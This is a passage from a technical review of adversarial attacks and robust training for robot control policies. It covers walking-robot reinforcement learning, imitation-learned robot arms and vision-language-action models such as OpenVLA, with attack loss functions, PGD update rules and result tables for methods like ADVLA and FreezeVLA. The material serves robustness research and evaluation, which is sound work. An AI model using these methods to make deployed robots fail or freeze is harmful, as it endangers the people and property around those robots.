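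Zhang and colleagues showed the same thing in a grid with traps and a goal. The policy was a lookup table, so the failure could not be due to a neural network. An adversary that shifted the reported position by a single cell made the policy walk into a trap repeatedly. A policy with memory, computed for this particular adversary, earned nearly full reward because it could compare the latest reading with its earlier readings and moves.

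Their training method for the walking robots, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), uses both ideas. It trains the adversary for a while with the policy fixed, then trains the policy with the adversary fixed, and repeats. The strongest version also uses a recurrent network to give the policy memory and adds the smoothness penalty.

| Policy | No attack | Random noise | Critic | MAD | RS | Learned adversary |
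|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO, Hopper, 2020 | 3,523 | 3,080 | 3,666 | 2,997 | 1,403 | – |
| SA-PPO, Walker2d, 2020 | 4,912 | 4,895 | 5,019 | 4,756 | 2,606 | – |
| SA-PPO, Humanoid, 2020 | 6,624 | 6,614 | 6,587 | 6,586 | 6,201 | – |
| SA-PPO, Hopper, 2021 | 3,705 | 2,710 | 3,789 | 2,652 | 1,130 | 1,076 |
| SA-PPO, Walker2d, 2021 | 4,487 | 4,867 | 4,875 | 3,668 | 3,808 | 2,908 |
| SA-PPO, Ant, 2021 | 4,292 | 4,986 | 4,805 | 4,662 | 3,412 | 2,511 |
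| SA-PPO, HalfCheetah, 2021 | 3,632 | 3,619 | 3,589 | 3,624 | 3,283 | 3,028 |
| Full ATLA, Hopper | 3,291 | 3,165 | 2,073 | 2,814 | 2,244 | 1,772 |
| Full ATLA, Walker2d | 3,842 | 3,927 | 3,884 | 3,836 | 3,239 | 3,663 |
| Full ATLA, Ant | 5,359 | 5,366 | 5,295 | 5,240 | 4,136 | 3,765 |
| Full ATLA, HalfCheetah | 6,157 | 6,164 | 5,991 | 5,790 | 4,806 | 5,058 |

In 2020 the smoothness penalty did not seem to reduce the clean reward, and the humanoid walked better with it. But in the 2021 results, SA-PPO earned 49 percent less clean reward than ordinary PPO on HalfCheetah and 25 percent less on Ant. Its HalfCheetah policy scores about 3,600 with no attack and under most attacks, as expected of a policy that barely reacts to its readings. A heavier penalty lowers the clean reward further, to 1,436 on Hopper with κ set to 1. No value of κ made SA-PPO as robust as ATLA on Hopper.

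Full ATLA lowered clean reward by 14 percent on Walker2d, 13 percent on HalfCheetah and 6 percent on Ant, but did not lower it on Hopper. It had the highest worst-case reward on all four robots. The method needed all three parts on Ant, where the lowest reward was 33 with alternating training alone, 716 with memory added and 3,765 with the penalty as well. With memory but no alternating training, it was −513.

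RS lowered reward more than the learned adversary did against two of the full ATLA policies, on Walker2d and HalfCheetah. No attack can lower reward more than an optimal one, so even a search over a hundred or more adversaries had not found the optimal attack. A tester should run several kinds of attack and report the lowest reward.

### Stronger attacks and better training, 2022 to 2026

Learning an attack on Ant is hard because the adversary has to choose 111 numbers at every step. In 2022 Sun and colleagues published PA-AD, an attack in which the adversary learns only which direction to push the robot's action. On Ant, this means choosing 8 numbers. An FGSM step then finds state readings that push the action in that direction.

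PA-AD exposed weaknesses in policies that had looked robust. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* reports that an SA-PPO policy for Walker2d scored 4,833 under MAD and 3,356 under the 2021 learned adversary, but only 997 under PA-AD. But PA-AD isn't always the strongest attack. An ordinary Hopper policy scored 823 under PA-AD and 79 under the 2021 learned adversary.

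The same paper examines why training against the strongest adversary lowers clean reward so much. Good but fragile policies score very low in training against this adversary. Gradual improvement often has to pass through them, so training gets stuck at a policy that is robust but slow. In a small example, about a third of the starting policies ended up at a poor solution of this kind.

The proposed remedy, BARPO, trains against a weaker adversary that maximises the change in the action distribution, as MAD does, instead of minimising reward. BARPO combines this with ordinary training on true readings. The table gives the clean reward and then the lowest reward under six attacks, for the median of 17 training runs.

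| Robot | Ordinary PPO | Trained against the strongest adversary | BARPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 / 79 | 2,101 / 1,001 | 3,684 / 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 / 336 | 2,095 / 1,270 | 4,732 / 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 / −213 | 1,412 / 1,079 | 4,837 / 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 / −3,107 | 1,709 / 1,648 | 5,024 / 2,825 |

Training against the strongest adversary reduced clean reward by 32 to 72 percent. BARPO avoided most of that loss and also performed better on every robot under the worst attack. Its robust policies still lost 34 to 64 percent of their reward under that attack.

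Alternating training needs about twice as much practice because the policy and the adversary each need their own rollouts. Nakanishi and colleagues set out to reduce this. They proved that, for a fixed policy, the adversary's best achievable value is the negative of the policy's worst-case value. A critic that learns the worst-case value can therefore guide the adversary without separate training. Their method, VALT, builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), which reuses old experience. On HalfCheetah, VALT needed 1 million simulated steps, compared with 10 million for ATLA.

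An ordinary SAC policy for HalfCheetah scored 10,985 without an attack and −51 under the worst one. The more robust of two VALT versions scored 6,027 without an attack and 4,647 under the worst one, so its clean reward was 45 percent lower than ordinary SAC's. The loss of reward under attack depends on the robot as well as the algorithm. On Hopper, ordinary SAC scored 3,199 without an attack and no lower than 2,979 under any attack. On Ant, random noise alone cut its reward from 6,583 to 996.

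On HalfCheetah, a version of the critic attack was the strongest attack on one VALT variant. It cut the policy's reward to 4,647, compared with 5,216 under the best learned adversary. The older learned adversary was the strongest attack on the other variant. The critic attack probably worked better on the first variant because VALT trains its critic to account for perturbations at later steps too, which an ordinary critic does not do in the two-step example.

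Researchers have also used learned adversaries to prepare real robots for ordinary disturbances. Zhang, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Motion Skills via Critical Adversarial Attacks for Humanoid Robots*, trained a walking policy for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. Their adversary perturbs both the readings and the motor commands, and is penalized for each step it attacks. It learned not to attack on flat ground and to attack as the robot reached a staircase. Policies trained against constant attacks became too cautious and lost more performance in undisturbed conditions. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines adversarial training more broadly, letting the adversary alter any part of the decision process, including the physics.

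In simulation, policies trained with random disturbances completed 94.4 percent of their tasks under such disturbances and none under the learned attack. Adversarially trained policies completed 97.4 percent under random disturbances and 95.7 percent under the attack. The team then compared the two kinds of training on the real robot without an attacker, running 20 trials on each of five surfaces. The adversarially trained policy succeeded in 90 of 100 trials, and the policy trained with random disturbances succeeded in 64. The largest gap was on stairs, where they succeeded in 17 and 9 trials, respectively.

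## Robot arms trained by imitation: Kalra et al. on one fixed perturbation

In the attacks on walking robots, the attacker computes a new perturbation at every step. A universal perturbation is a fixed pattern that the attacker computes in advance and adds to every image. Kalra and colleagues tested such patterns on simulated robot arms with policies trained by behaviour cloning, which learns from recorded demonstrations. These pair each image with the action a person took, so the attacker can treat that action as the correct answer and push the policy away from it, as with the label on a photograph.

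### One pattern for many images

In *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016), Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues found the first such patterns, for ImageNet classifiers. Their algorithm goes through a set of images one at a time. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm computes the smallest extra change that would, adds it to the pattern and clips the result to the budget. With 10,000 images and a budget of 10 out of 255, the patterns changed the labels of 78 to 94 percent of new images on six networks. For GoogLeNet, 500 images, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes, were enough to change more than 30 percent of labels.

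They attribute this to the boundaries between labels, which lie in similar directions from many images. Images from a camera facing a robot's table are far more alike than ImageNet photographs, so one pattern should work at least as well on the robot's images.

A policy that outputs continuous movements has no label boundary to cross, so Kalra and colleagues follow the loss gradient instead. *Universal Adversarial Training* (2018) had already used gradient steps on classifiers because they find a pattern much faster than the original search. The method works as follows:

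1. Add the current pattern δ to every recorded image, compute the gradient of the policy's loss for each, and sum the gradients.
2. Move each value of δ by a small step α in the direction of the sum's sign.
3. Clip each value to between −ε and ε, and repeat.

In symbols,

δ ← clip( δ + α · sign( Σᵢ ∇L(oᵢ + δ, aᵢ) ), −ε, ε ),

where oᵢ is a recorded image and aᵢ the demonstrated action. This is PGD with one perturbation shared by all the images. If a pixel's slopes in three images are 5, −1 and −1, the sum is 3 and the pixel gets brighter, though that lowers the loss on two of the three. A few images with steep slopes can therefore decide the pattern. *Universal Adversarial Training* caps the loss on each image, which limits this effect.

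The same algorithm is still a standard baseline. *CIVA* (2026), which attacks agents that plan with a learned model of their world, compares its method with a version of that algorithm that averages the gradient over small batches.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training* (2024), a survey, reports that computing a fixed pattern takes tens to thousands of passes through the network beforehand and none while the policy runs. It rates fixed patterns as less effective than perturbations made for each observation. On the loss for a single image, the best possible perturbation must do at least as well as the fixed pattern, because the attacker could always choose that pattern. Over a whole rollout, however, a fixed pattern could be more effective, since it may push the robot the same way at every step.

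### Five policies and their losses

People do the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a policy that minimises squared error learns the average and hits the obstacle. Kalra and colleagues attacked one such policy and four designs that can represent several good actions at once. The attack on each policy raises that policy's own training loss.

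**Plain behaviour cloning** outputs one action, and its loss is the squared error ‖π(o + δ) − a‖².

**The recurrent mixture policy (LSTM-GMM)** has a memory of earlier steps and outputs several bell curves over actions, each with a weight wₖ, a mean μₖ and a spread σₖ. Its loss is the negative log-likelihood of the demonstrated action:

−log Σₖ wₖ N(a; μₖ, σₖ).

Suppose one curve represents "pass on the left" with weight 0.6 and another represents "pass on the right" with weight 0.4, and the demonstrator went left. An attack that cuts the left weight to 0.1 raises the loss by log 6, or about 1.8. The robot will now usually pass on the right, which may work just as well.

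**The energy model (implicit behaviour cloning, or IBC)** takes an image and a candidate action and outputs a number called the energy, which is low for good actions. To act, the policy draws 1,024 random actions, keeps mostly those with low energy, adds a little noise to them, and repeats with less noise each time. It then takes the best one left. The training loss contrasts the demonstrated action a with random alternatives ãⱼ:

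−log [ e^(−E(o,a)) / ( e^(−E(o,a)) + Σⱼ e^(−E(o,ãⱼ)) ) ].

If the demonstrated action has an energy of 1 and two alternatives have energies of 3 and 4, the loss is 0.17. If a perturbation raises the demonstrated action's energy to 3, the loss rises to 0.86. If it instead raises all three energies by 2, the loss stays at 0.17 and the policy chooses the same action.

An earlier version of the paper describes a per-frame attack that is designed only to raise the energy of the action the policy would have taken. The attack can improve its loss by raising the energies of all actions together, without changing what the robot does. The printed pseudocode also has the sign reversed, so following it literally would lower the intended action's energy.

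**The diffusion policy** starts with random numbers in place of a sequence of 16 actions and removes noise from them over 100 steps. During training, the network sees a demonstrated sequence with known noise n added and has to estimate the noise. Its loss is

‖ε_θ(a + n, k, o + δ) − n‖²,

where ε_θ is the network and k identifies the denoising step. Suppose the right command is 0.3 and the added noise is 0.5, so the network receives 0.8. If it estimates the noise as 0.5, subtracting gives 0.3 again. If a perturbed image makes it estimate 0.2, the result is 0.6.

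**The quantised transformer (VQ-BeT)** represents actions with a limited set of learned codes. The attack increases the loss for predicting the right code. Kalra and colleagues found this policy the most vulnerable in the earlier version, and suggested that a slight change in the image can switch the code and abruptly change the action.

### White-box results on three tasks

The three tasks come from robomimic, a public benchmark. In Lift, the arm raises a small cube from a table. In Can, it moves a drink can from a large bin to a smaller one. In Square, it fits a square nut over a vertical rod, which requires precise alignment. The perturbation covers the images from both cameras and has the usual budget of 0.0625. Each result comes from 150 rollouts.

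| Policy on Lift | No attack | Perturbation computed on the policy itself | Share of success lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0.97 | 0.07 | 93% |
| Diffusion policy | 1.00 | 0.47 | 53% |
| Energy model | 0.76 | 0.69 | 9% |

Kalra and colleagues report that their white-box attacks cut average task success by at least 65 percent. The effect varied widely, and the energy model lost only 7 points on Lift. The standard error on that difference was about 5 points, so chance alone could explain the loss.

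The numbers also changed a lot between versions of the paper. The diffusion policy's success on Lift fell from 1.00 to 0.00 in the earlier version, rather than to 0.47 as in the later one. Sampling error can't account for this gap, so something else must have changed, such as the trained policy or the details of the attack. The earlier version also includes results for smaller budgets. At 4/256, a quarter of the main budget, three of the five policies had substantial losses.

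### Attacks on diffusion policies, frame by frame

Chen, Xue and Chen (2024) had already attacked diffusion policies in *Diffusion Policy Attacker*, mainly with a new perturbation for each input. Computing a perturbation by running the policy, measuring how far its action has moved and sending the gradient back through the whole denoising chain is slow, because the chain runs the network many times.

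Their shortcut attacks one denoising step at a time. At each PGD step, they pick a denoising step at random, add noise to a good action and follow the gradient that raises the network's noise-prediction error. For a targeted attack, they add the noise to the action they want and lower the error instead. If the target action is 1.0 and the noise is 0.5, the network receives 1.5. A network that would normally predict an action near 0.3 will estimate the noise as about 1.2. The attack alters the image until the estimate is close to 0.5, which makes the predicted action close to 1.0.

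Kalra et al. compared the losses on a Lift policy whose denoising network is a transformer, using 50 sign steps and a perturbation budget of 0.03 on a 0 to 1 scale.

| Loss | Aim | Time per attack | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final action, full chain | Any error | about 70 s | 1.00 |
| Final action, full chain | Chosen action | about 67 s | 0.52 |
| Final action, 8-step chain | Any error | about 6.5 s | 0.90 |
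| Final action, 8-step chain | Chosen action | about 5.8 s | 0.24 |
| Noise prediction | Any error | about 1.8 s | 0.62 |
| Noise prediction | Chosen action | about 1.3 s | 0.02 |

The attack in the last row made the policy fail almost every time, but a tester who ran only the attack in the first row, which had the same budget, would conclude that the policy was completely robust. The chosen action set every output to 1, so it pushed the arm the same way in every frame. An attack that accepts any error may push the arm one way in one frame and back in a later one.

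The advantage of the noise-prediction loss is less clear on Push-T, where the robot pushes a T-shaped block onto a target area. All three losses lowered the average score from 0.75 to 0.11 in attacks aimed at a chosen action, so the noise-prediction loss saved time but did no more damage than the other two. Even 1.3 seconds is too slow for a moving arm, because a policy that executes 8 actions at 20 per second before its next observation leaves the attacker only 0.4 seconds.

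Kalra and colleagues' own per-frame attack, described in the earlier version, instead saves computation by attacking the action only during the last 20 of the 100 denoising steps, after the action has begun to take shape.

Chen and colleagues then compared fixed patterns with per-frame perturbations. Each entry gives success over 50 rollouts each for a transformer policy and then a convolutional one. Tool hang is a harder task in which the arm assembles a small stand and hangs a tool on it.

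| Attack, budget 0.03 | Lift | Can | Square | Tool hang |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.92 / 0.98 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.86 / 0.80 |
| Random noise | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.88 / 1.00 | 0.82 / 0.94 | 0.82 / 0.72 |
| Fixed, any error | 0.80 / 1.00 | 0.10 / 0.00 | 0.04 / 0.62 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Fixed, chosen action | 0.94 / 1.00 | 0.08 / 0.20 | 0.00 / 0.90 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Per-frame, any error | 0.62 / 1.00 | 0.02 / 0.02 | 0.00 / 0.38 | 0.00 / 0.00 |
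| Per-frame, chosen action | 0.02 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.54 | 0.00 / 0.00 |

On Can and Tool hang, the fixed patterns did nearly as much damage as the per-frame attacks and required no computation during the rollout. On Lift, they damaged the transformer policy much less than the per-frame attacks did. The convolutional Lift policy withstood every attack at this budget, but Kalra and colleagues made a convolutional diffusion policy fail on the same task at about twice the budget.

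These success rates are upper limits on the policies' robustness. In a separate test on the transformer Lift policy, success under the any-error attack fell from 0.94 to 0.80 to 0.66 as the number of steps rose from 10 to 20 to 50, with no sign of levelling off.

The perturbation is fixed only for a given camera and frame position. The policies take two frames at a time, and Chen and colleagues compute a separate pattern for each camera and each position, making four patterns for two cameras. The same frame therefore carries one pattern when it is the newer of the two and another when it is the older. An attacker who controls only the camera feed could not change the pattern on a frame in this way, an objection Hussenot and colleagues raised to attacks on stacked Atari frames.

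Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack works on the encoder. They compared the encoder's features for 1,000 images before and after an attack, and found that the features shifted much more in a Can policy that failed under attack than in a Lift policy that did not. However, the denoising network receives the image only as those features, so any successful attack has to shift them. The measurement shows that the Lift encoder was harder to disturb, but not how large a shift each denoising network could have tolerated.

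### The random-noise control

Kalra and colleagues report that transfer attacks, computed on a different policy, reduced success on Lift by up to 88 percent. That figure is for the recurrent policy, whose success rate fell to 0.11, so its rate without an attack was about 0.9. Random noise alone lowered the rate to 0.41. Noise therefore accounts for about 0.5 of the total fall of about 0.8, and the direction of the perturbation accounts for the remaining 0.3. In Li and colleagues' test of a world-action model, random noise within the same budget as the query attack also accounted for most of the damage.

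Patches need the same control. Chen and colleagues placed a small printed square on the simulated table, covering about 5 percent of the image. Their optimised patch reduced the transformer policy's success rate on Tool hang from 0.86 to 0.02, but a patch of random noise alone reduced it to 0.12. On Can, the random patch made little difference (0.94 against 0.92), while the optimised one reduced the success rate to 0.44.

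The comparison with noise also depends on how the noise is drawn. Kalra and colleagues' earlier version used Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of ε, so about a third of the values exceed the attacker's budget. This noise has the same root-mean-square size as a pattern that moves every value by exactly ε, so the comparison is fair in L2 but favors the noise in L-infinity. Chen and colleagues clipped their noise to the budget, which shrinks its root-mean-square size to about 0.72ε. Some of their attack's advantage over noise may come from this difference in size. A random pattern of +ε and −ε, held fixed for the whole rollout, would be a closer match for a universal perturbation.

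### Perturbations from another policy

A perturbation's effect can depend heavily on the weights of the network it was computed on. On Lift, the diffusion policy succeeded in 47% of rollouts when Kalra and colleagues computed the perturbation on the policy itself, but in 97% when they computed it on the same kind of policy from another training run. An attacker who knew the algorithm and architecture but not the weights would have achieved almost nothing, and a tester who tried only the transferred perturbation would have missed the 53% failure rate.

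The earlier version of the paper includes every pairing of the five methods. The table gives success under random noise, the most harmful perturbation from any of the other four methods, and the policy's own perturbation, in that order.

| Target policy | Lift | Can | Square |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain behaviour cloning | 0.96 / 0.82 / 0.00 | 0.62 / 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.42 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Recurrent mixture | 0.84 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.94 / 0.24 / 0.00 | 0.36 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
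| Energy model | 0.80 / 0.72 / 0.64 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 / 0.00 |
| Diffusion policy | 1.00 / 1.00 / 0.00 | 1.00 / 0.42 / 0.00 | 0.98 / 0.94 / 0.00 |
| Quantised transformer | 0.98 / 0.94 / 0.00 | 0.96 / 0.68 / 0.04 | 0.64 / 0.32 / 0.00 |

Some perturbations clearly transfer between methods with very different losses. The policies all use a ResNet-18 image encoder, though each trained its own copy. Transfer isn't symmetrical, since on Square the diffusion policy's perturbation reduced both plain cloning and the recurrent policy to zero, while no other method's perturbation brought the diffusion policy below 0.94. The middle figures also assume an attacker who happens to choose the best of four sources. An attack from an average source would be weaker, and the same applies to the paper's "up to" figures of 88, 99 and 100 percent for Lift, Can and Square.

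The recurrent policy scored 0.84 under noise on Lift in this version and 0.41 in the later one, so a noise result from one set of experiments can't serve as the control for another.

Changing the encoder protected some policies from the perturbations but not others. Kalra and colleagues computed perturbations on policies with a ResNet-18 encoder and applied them to policies with the larger ResNet-50. On Lift, the diffusion policy still succeeded in every rollout and the quantised transformer in 98%, but the recurrent policy's success rate fell from 100% to 25%. On Can, the diffusion policy's success rate fell from 87.5% to 30%.

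### What a low clean success rate hides

The energy model hardly worked on Can and Square even without an attack. In the earlier version, its clean success on Can was 0.09. A perturbation that lowers this to zero reduces success by 9 percentage points, but the relative loss is 100 percent, the same as for a policy that fell from perfect success to zero. Kalra and colleagues report losses of 100 percent for this model and note in a footnote that its clean performance was close to zero.

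When a policy nearly always fails even without an attack, testing it under attack shows little about the attack's effect. The energy model's success rates of zero on Can and Square are consistent with either extreme fragility or no effect from the perturbation. The ResNet-50 version of the recurrent policy has a milder form of this problem on Can, where its success rate fell from 0.25 to 0.00.

When Kalra and colleagues applied the perturbation made for plain cloning on Lift to plain cloning on Square, success rose by 40 percent. They suggest that chance may explain this, or that a small disturbance sometimes frees a stuck robot. When the clean success rate is well below 1, the rate can rise or fall by chance, and expressing the change as a percentage of the clean rate makes it look larger.

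Differences in task difficulty also complicate comparisons. An action error that still lets the arm lift a cube in Lift can cause failure in Square, where a slightly misaligned nut won't go over the rod. Chen and colleagues' convolutional policies show this pattern. Under the per-frame, any-error attack, their success rates were 1.00 on Lift, 0.38 on Square and zero on Tool hang.

### Does randomness in action generation protect a policy?

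The energy model and the diffusion policy both start from random numbers, so they can produce different actions from the same image. In the earlier version, Kalra and colleagues found these two more robust than the others and attributed this to the randomness.

Randomness can certainly weaken a careless attack, but an attacker can get round it by averaging gradients over many random draws, as Athalye and colleagues did with randomised classifiers. This works because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients:

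∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇f(t(x))],

where t is the random part. The attack on a universal pattern already sums gradients over a large set of images. If each image comes with its own random draw, the sum averages over the randomness at no extra cost.

A diffusion policy also uses the image at every denoising step, so a perturbation that biases the noise estimate does so at each step, and the random numbers at the start do not correct it. Yin, Chai and colleagues (2026), in *Test-time Adversarial Takeover*, tested this on Push-T with fixed patches that push the robot in a chosen direction. When they raised the number of denoising steps from 3 to 20, the average shift in the action rose from 140 to 152 pixels. The patches moved the action in the intended direction on 98.5 percent of test images when the policy added fresh noise at every step, and on 99.0 percent when it added none after the start.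 Averaging over random draws while computing the patch made a negligible difference. Their patches covered a quarter of the image and had four times Kalra and colleagues' budget, so the results may not carry over to faint patterns.

Chen and colleagues' results are stronger evidence against the explanation. All their policies generate actions from random noise, yet under the same attack some succeeded every time and others never did, so randomness can't explain the difference. The denoising network and the task had far more influence on the outcome.

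It is unclear why the energy model's success rate fell so little on Lift. The attack may have been weak, since random alternatives rarely fall close to the demonstrated action and so provide little information about the choices the policy faces. But in the paper's earlier version, the same perturbation that left the energy model at 0.64 reduced the recurrent policy to 0.10, so the pattern itself was harmful. The Push-T results don't resolve the question because the paper's versions contradict each other. The energy model's success rate there is 0.74 with no attack, but under its own universal perturbation it is 0.14 in one table and 0.63 in another.

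## Vision-language-action models: action tokens and flow matching

The robot arms in the previous section each used a policy trained for one task. A vision-language-action model (VLA) starts from a large network already trained on images and text, then learns many tasks from robot demonstrations. Most VLAs produce actions in one of two ways. Token models choose each number of a movement from a fixed set of values, much as a language model chooses its next word. Flow-matching models start with random numbers and turn them into a chunk of actions over several steps. An attacker can compute a gradient through either design, but the two designs require different losses. Attacking with a poorly chosen loss can make a fragile model look robust.

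### Cross-entropy over bins

For each movement number, OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion weights, outputs one token by giving each of 256 equal bins a probability and choosing the most probable. An action is therefore seven classifications in a row, and the attacks on image classifiers carry over. The usual loss is the cross-entropy added up over the seven tokens:

L = −Σᵢ log pᵢ(yᵢ | o + δ),

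where yᵢ is the bin that the attacker treats as correct for number i. The model's own choices on the clean image can serve as these labels, as they did for the Atari policies. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (2026) attacks OpenVLA this way with ten PGD steps, each a quarter of the budget. *Reasoning as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) does the same to a model with 2,048 bins per number.

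OpenVLA produces its seven action tokens one at a time, each depending on the ones before it. An attacker can get all seven losses from a single pass by feeding in the label tokens as if the model had already chosen them, as Ye and colleagues do with their target tokens. This loss doesn't account for how a wrong first token influences the next six in a real rollout.

A more serious weakness is that the loss depends only on the probability of the correct bin, not on how the remaining probability is spread over the other bins. Suppose each number runs from −1 to 1, so a bin is about 0.008 wide, and the correct bin is in the middle. An attack that lowers this bin's probability to 0.01 gives a loss of 4.6. The loss is the same whether the robot picks the next bin, which changes the command by about 0.008, or the last bin, which changes it by about 1. Wang and colleagues point out that a shift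 to a neighbouring bin barely affects a real robot.

### An expected-action loss

Wang and colleagues repair this by using the value of each bin. They multiply each bin's value bⱼ by its probability pⱼ and add up the results to get an expected action:

ā = Σⱼ pⱼbⱼ.

The attack then minimises (ā − a_far)², where a_far is the end of the range farther from the correct action. Probability on a distant bin now counts for more than probability on a near one. In the table's three-bin example, the expected action is 0.16 and the attacker wants to raise it. Each slope is the rate at which a quantity rises as the network's score for that bin increases.

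| Bin value | Probability | Slope of cross-entropy | Slope of expected action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (correct) | 0.80 | −0.20 | −0.048 |
| 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.006 |
| 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.042 |

The cross-entropy gradient pushes the nearby bin up three times as hard as the distant one, only because the model already assigns it a higher probability, whereas the gradient of the expected action pushes the distant bin up seven times as hard as the nearby one.

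Wang and colleagues compared the two losses using patches aimed at the three position numbers. The average deviation was 11.4 percent of the largest possible deviation with cross-entropy and 17.9 percent with the expected action. Patches computed with either loss made the robot fail in nearly every rollout, so the success rates were almost the same. The rates differed more when they computed the patches on an OpenVLA model trained on real-robot data and tested them on the simulation models. The robot then failed in 78.8 percent of rollouts with cross-entropy and 100 percent with the expected action.

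They also tried a loss based on direction, which is low when the attacked movement points away from the correct one and ends far from it:

α cos(a_adv, a) + β / ‖a_adv − a‖₂.

Here a_adv is the attacked movement, and α and β weight the two terms. As described in the first section, this attack caused a larger deviation than the cross-entropy attack but fewer failures.

The expected-action loss has a weakness too, because it uses the average action, while the robot executes the most probable bin. If an attack leaves 60 percent of the probability on 0.1 and moves 40 percent to 1.0, the expected action rises to 0.46, but the robot still executes 0.1. The loss also requires each token to stand for a single value. Some models use the FAST tokenizer, which encodes a whole chunk of actions as a short series of tokens, so they have no list of bin values to average. *AttackVLA* (2025), a benchmark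 of attacks, therefore excludes such a model from its tests of Wang and colleagues' two untargeted losses.

### ADVLA: attacking the image features

An attacker can also ignore the actions altogether. In OpenVLA, two image encoders turn the picture into features, and a projection layer converts these into the form that the language model reads. *ADVLA* (2025) pushes the projected features F away from their values on the clean image, using the loss

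1 − cos(F(o + δ), F(o)).

This attack needs the weights of the encoders and the projection layer but not the language model's, so it is a grey-box attack. As in the action-difference attack on walking robots, the gradient is zero on the clean input, so the attack has to start from random noise.

The tests used four OpenVLA models, one for each ten-task suite of LIBERO (Spatial, Object, Goal and Long), with 500 rollouts per suite. The attack computed a new perturbation for every camera image, in steps of 1/255. Without an attack, the robot failed in 23.5 percent of rollouts.

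| Budget | PGD steps | Failure under random noise | Failure under ADVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 2 | 24.3% | 39.2% |
| 4/255 | 4 | 25.2% | 90.7% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 25.2% | 99.6% |
| 4/255 | 6 | 25.2% | 100% |
| 8/255 | 8 | 23.9% | 100% |

Random noise had almost no effect at any of these budgets, unlike in Li and colleagues' test of a world-action model, so nearly all the damage here comes from the direction of the perturbation.

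The result at 2/255 probably understates the model's weakness. A pixel that starts at one edge of the allowed range needs four steps to reach the other, but the attack took only two. At 4/255, one extra step raised the failure rate by 9 points.

The larger results may come from perturbations that exceed the stated budget of 4/255. The printed equations clip each step to the budget but not the accumulated perturbation. If the code does the same, starting noise of up to 4/255 and six steps of 1/255 could change a pixel by as much as 10/255. A replication would need to measure the final perturbation to confirm that it stays within 4/255.

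ADVLA also has versions guided by attention, the weights that show which parts of the image the encoder uses most. One version changes only the tenth of the image with the highest attention, mostly the robot arm. It caused 91.4 percent failure at 4/255 with four steps, about the same as changing the whole image. Another multiplies the gradient by the attention weights before taking its sign, which raised the reported failure rate at 2/255 from 39.2 to 47.4 percent. That gap is too large to be chance over 2,000 rollouts, but the weighting should make almost no difference, because multiplying a gradient by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The code therefore probably differs from the published formula.

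### FreezeVLA: one image, many instructions

*FreezeVLA* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) aims instead to make robots controlled by token models stop moving. OpenVLA can output a "do nothing" token, and other models have a token that ends the action sequence. The attack uses cross-entropy to make that token more likely. The distance between bins does not matter because the attack has a single target token.

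Their attacker has the model's weights but does not know what instruction the user will give. A perturbation computed for "open the drawer" may not work when the user asks for the bowl. The attack therefore adds up the gradients for 20 different instructions, just as a universal perturbation adds them up over many images:

δ ← clip( δ − α · sign( Σₚ ∇L(o + δ, p) ), −ε, ε ),

where p is an instruction and L is the cross-entropy towards the freezing token. Between updates, the full method also replaces words in the instructions with synonyms that make freezing less likely, so that the image has to work against harder cases. All versions took 100 steps of 1/255 within a budget of 4/255. The table gives the share of images that froze the model, averaged over the four LIBERO suites.

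| Attack | SpatialVLA | OpenVLA | Model named as π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.0% | 8.3% | 0.0% |
| PGD, one instruction | 20.1% | 17.0% | 2.5% |
| PGD, 20 randomly chosen instructions | 49.0% | 92.0% | 25.4% |
| PGD, 20 instructions from a language model | 70.1% | 93.4% | 49.1% |
| The same with synonym search | 73.3% | 95.4% | 59.8% |

Most of the gain comes from using several varied instructions. The synonym search added only 2 to 3 points on SpatialVLA and OpenVLA and about 11 on the third model. The low figures for ordinary PGD show that a perturbation made for one instruction often fails under another. *AttackVLA* describes PGD as a weak attack on VLAs on the basis of these figures, but they do not show that, since an attacker who knew the user's instruction would not face this problem.

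The third model is probably π0-fast, the version of Physical Intelligence's VLA π0 that outputs tokens, rather than the flow-matching version. *AttackVLA* gives identical scores for π0-fast. The attack also fits that version better, because it tries to make the end-of-sequence token more likely, and a flow-matching model has no such token. The 59.8 percent therefore can't be relied on as evidence about flow matching.

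Wang, Li and colleagues counted the individual images on which the attack produced a freezing action, and did not run complete rollouts. On SpatialVLA, the attack succeeded on almost no images at a perturbation bound of 1/255 and on more than 95 percent on average at 8/255. They argue that freezing should last, since a robot that stays still keeps seeing the same scene and the same perturbation keeps working. That is plausible, but the per-image rates are not comparable with the rollout failure rates for ADVLA.

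### The gradient through a flow-matching model

A flow-matching model learns how to move random noise towards a good action. During training, it takes a demonstrated chunk of actions a and random noise n and mixes them:

x_τ = τa + (1 − τ)n,

where the flow time τ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished action). The network sees x_τ, τ and the camera image, and learns to predict the velocity a − n. To act, the model starts from fresh noise x₀ and takes K steps:

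xₖ₊₁ = xₖ + (1/K) v(xₖ, k/K, o).

In flow matching, the network directly predicts the velocity that carries noise to a command, whereas diffusion policies remove estimated noise. If a single command starts as noise at −0.5 and its correct value is 0.3, the velocity is 0.8, and ten steps of 0.08 reach the correct value. If a perturbed image adds 0.1 to the velocity at every step, the robot receives a command of 0.4 instead.

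A perturbation affects each step in two ways. It changes the velocity the network predicts, and it changes the point xₖ from which the network has to predict. The gradient has to account for both:

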